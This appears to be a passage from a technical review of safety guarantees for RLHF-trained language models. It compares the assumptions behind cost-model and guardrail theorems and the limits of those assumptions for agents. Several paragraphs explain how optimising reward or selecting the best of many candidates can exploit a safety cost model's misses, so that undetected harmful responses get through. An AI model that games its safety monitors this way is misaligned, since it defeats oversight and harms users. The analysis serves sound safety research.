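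When the learner cannot take any risk, it shows the baseline response next to one it can learn from, because comparing the baseline with itself would give a random result. The constraint counts only the better of the two responses, so a user could see a harmful response beside an acceptable one without any violation. The guarantee is therefore better suited to harms like poor recommendations than to dangerous advice. The proof also assumes that the true utility function belongs to the model class.

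| Work | What the theorem bounds | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chittepu and colleagues, 2025 | Expected predicted cost | Unchanged prompt distribution, normal average score |
| Hong and colleagues | Reward regret, with penalty | Known ζ, finite class, light-tailed noise |
| Lee and colleagues | Reward regret, from below | Applies to every learner, in the worst case |
| Chen and colleagues | Expected harm as judges perceive it | Known link, safe start, repeatable trials |
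| Deb and colleagues | Preference score relative to a baseline | Realizable utility, known bounds on baseline scores |

### Evidence on missed harms

Dai and colleagues designed their evaluation prompts around the same 14 harm categories that the crowdworkers used, so the 2.45% figure mainly reflects harms that the labels cover. One could test unseen harms directly by removing one category from the training data and counting how often the trained cost model misses harms of that kind.

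*UniGuard* (2026) distinguishes several ways an input can be new to a guardrail. A log of an agent's actions may be in an unfamiliar format, or an external policy may change which cases count as unsafe. A new category of harm resembles a changed policy, because the text may look familiar while the correct verdict is different. High accuracy on unfamiliar formats is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail will recognize unfamiliar harms.

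*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) seeks formal guarantees for guardrail classifiers. It trains them on one safety dataset and evaluates them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records from another, Toxigen, which contains toxic and benign statements about minority groups. The paper describes the most permissive decision boundary that still catches every harmful record, and calls this a zero-miss guarantee "on the observed dataset". If a designer sets a boundary this way using 100 random harmful records, the miss rate on further records of the same kind is below 3% with 95% confidence. The calculation gives no bound for other kinds of harm, such as fraud or dangerous medical advice.

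Selecting among a language model's responses can exploit a cost model's errors, whether or not training also exploits them. Suppose 2.5% of the language model's responses are harmful and the cost model misses 14% of those, so 0.35% of all responses are harmful and pass. If these responses have the highest predicted reward, a system that picks the best of 100 candidates chooses one of them 30% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, it does so 97% of the time.

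The experiments provide only indirect evidence that this happens. In Dai and colleagues' first round, the cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly. In the second round, a newly fitted cost model classified only 84.5% correctly. The second-round responses came from a policy that had already been trained against a cost model, but the researchers had also added prompts on which that policy failed, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop.

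*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares two policies that have almost the same average predicted cost but different results in harmlessness comparisons. The first, trained with Safe RLHF, had an average predicted cost of −2.97 and beat the starting model on harmlessness in 76.5% of comparisons. The second had an average predicted cost of −3.03 and beat the starting model in 82.1%.

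Results also differ on whether pursuing reward leads towards harm. In the same paper, a model trained on reward alone still won 60.7% of harmlessness comparisons, which the paper attributes to a positive correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, training on helpfulness alone lowered the safety margin to about −0.9. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues started from a policy that already met the limit, so there was more safety to lose. Hong and colleagues also note that a penalty for leaving the reference policy may not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, where a few responses have enormous errors. Their theorem excludes such errors.

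### Checking the conditions one by one

The level ε is unknown for open-ended text because it is a maximum over all responses, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Testing finds only errors common enough to appear in a sample, so it can estimate v but not ε. When ζ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running their algorithm with several guesses of its value, but like earlier methods of this kind, this preserves the regret guarantee and not the safety guarantee.

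The dimension was small in Chen and colleagues' experiment, at eight, but much larger in Lee and colleagues', at 3,072. When training adjusts a whole network, there is no fixed list of features, so the linear theorems do not apply as stated. A designer would need to bound some other measure of complexity, such as Hong and colleagues' D.

Language models have an advantage over drugs because their trials can be repeated. The same prompt and random seed reproduce a response, and any number of people can read it before a user does. A harmful response can therefore be discovered without harming anyone, so the limits on safe detection are less severe than for a learner whose every trial can cause harm. This advantage disappears when the model acts as an agent, because an action such as deleting a company's records cannot be repeated unless it happens in a copy of the system that behaves like the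 original.

**Is harm observed after the act?** Methods that count violations, such as the conformal rule of Zhang and colleagues, work only if the developer can observe the harm. An insult is visible in the text, but a wrong dose in medical advice may injure someone without the developer ever hearing of it.

Refusal is a safe fallback for most single questions, though it makes the model less useful. But a person who describes an overdose and gets no answer may come to harm, and an agent that stops halfway through a data transfer can leave both systems damaged. HC-RLHF has a related problem, because when it finds no solution, the developer may return to a base model that is itself unsafe. In Dai and colleagues' study, for example, the starting model gave harmful responses to 53% of the evaluation prompts.

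The theory transfers most convincingly where its arguments do not depend on linear functions. Errors in the cost model threaten safety only when they understate costs, whether the model has two weights or a billion, and two worlds that produce the same labels still cannot be told apart. The bounds with e^η and √(Cv) apply directly to language models if the trained policy meets their conditions. Chen and colleagues' theorem also explicitly covers prompts and responses.

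One reason to treat the rest as an analogy is that the certification rule needs an upper confidence bound on cost, which the cost models of Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF don't provide. They give one score per response, with no interval around it and no set of rival hypotheses like the Bayesian oracle's, so there is nothing to widen by ε. The lower bounds are worst-case results, and the features of a well-trained language model may suit real harms much better than the worst case assumes. Most of the experiments described here also use models with seven billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than current frontier systems.

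The analogy comes closest to providing a usable guarantee in narrow applications. A company whose chatbot answers billing questions can list most of the possible harms, keep the model near a tested reference, have people label thousands of responses before release, and hand difficult cases to staff. For an agent with access to email, code and payments, the list of possible harms is open-ended, some actions are irreversible, and stopping may itself do damage.
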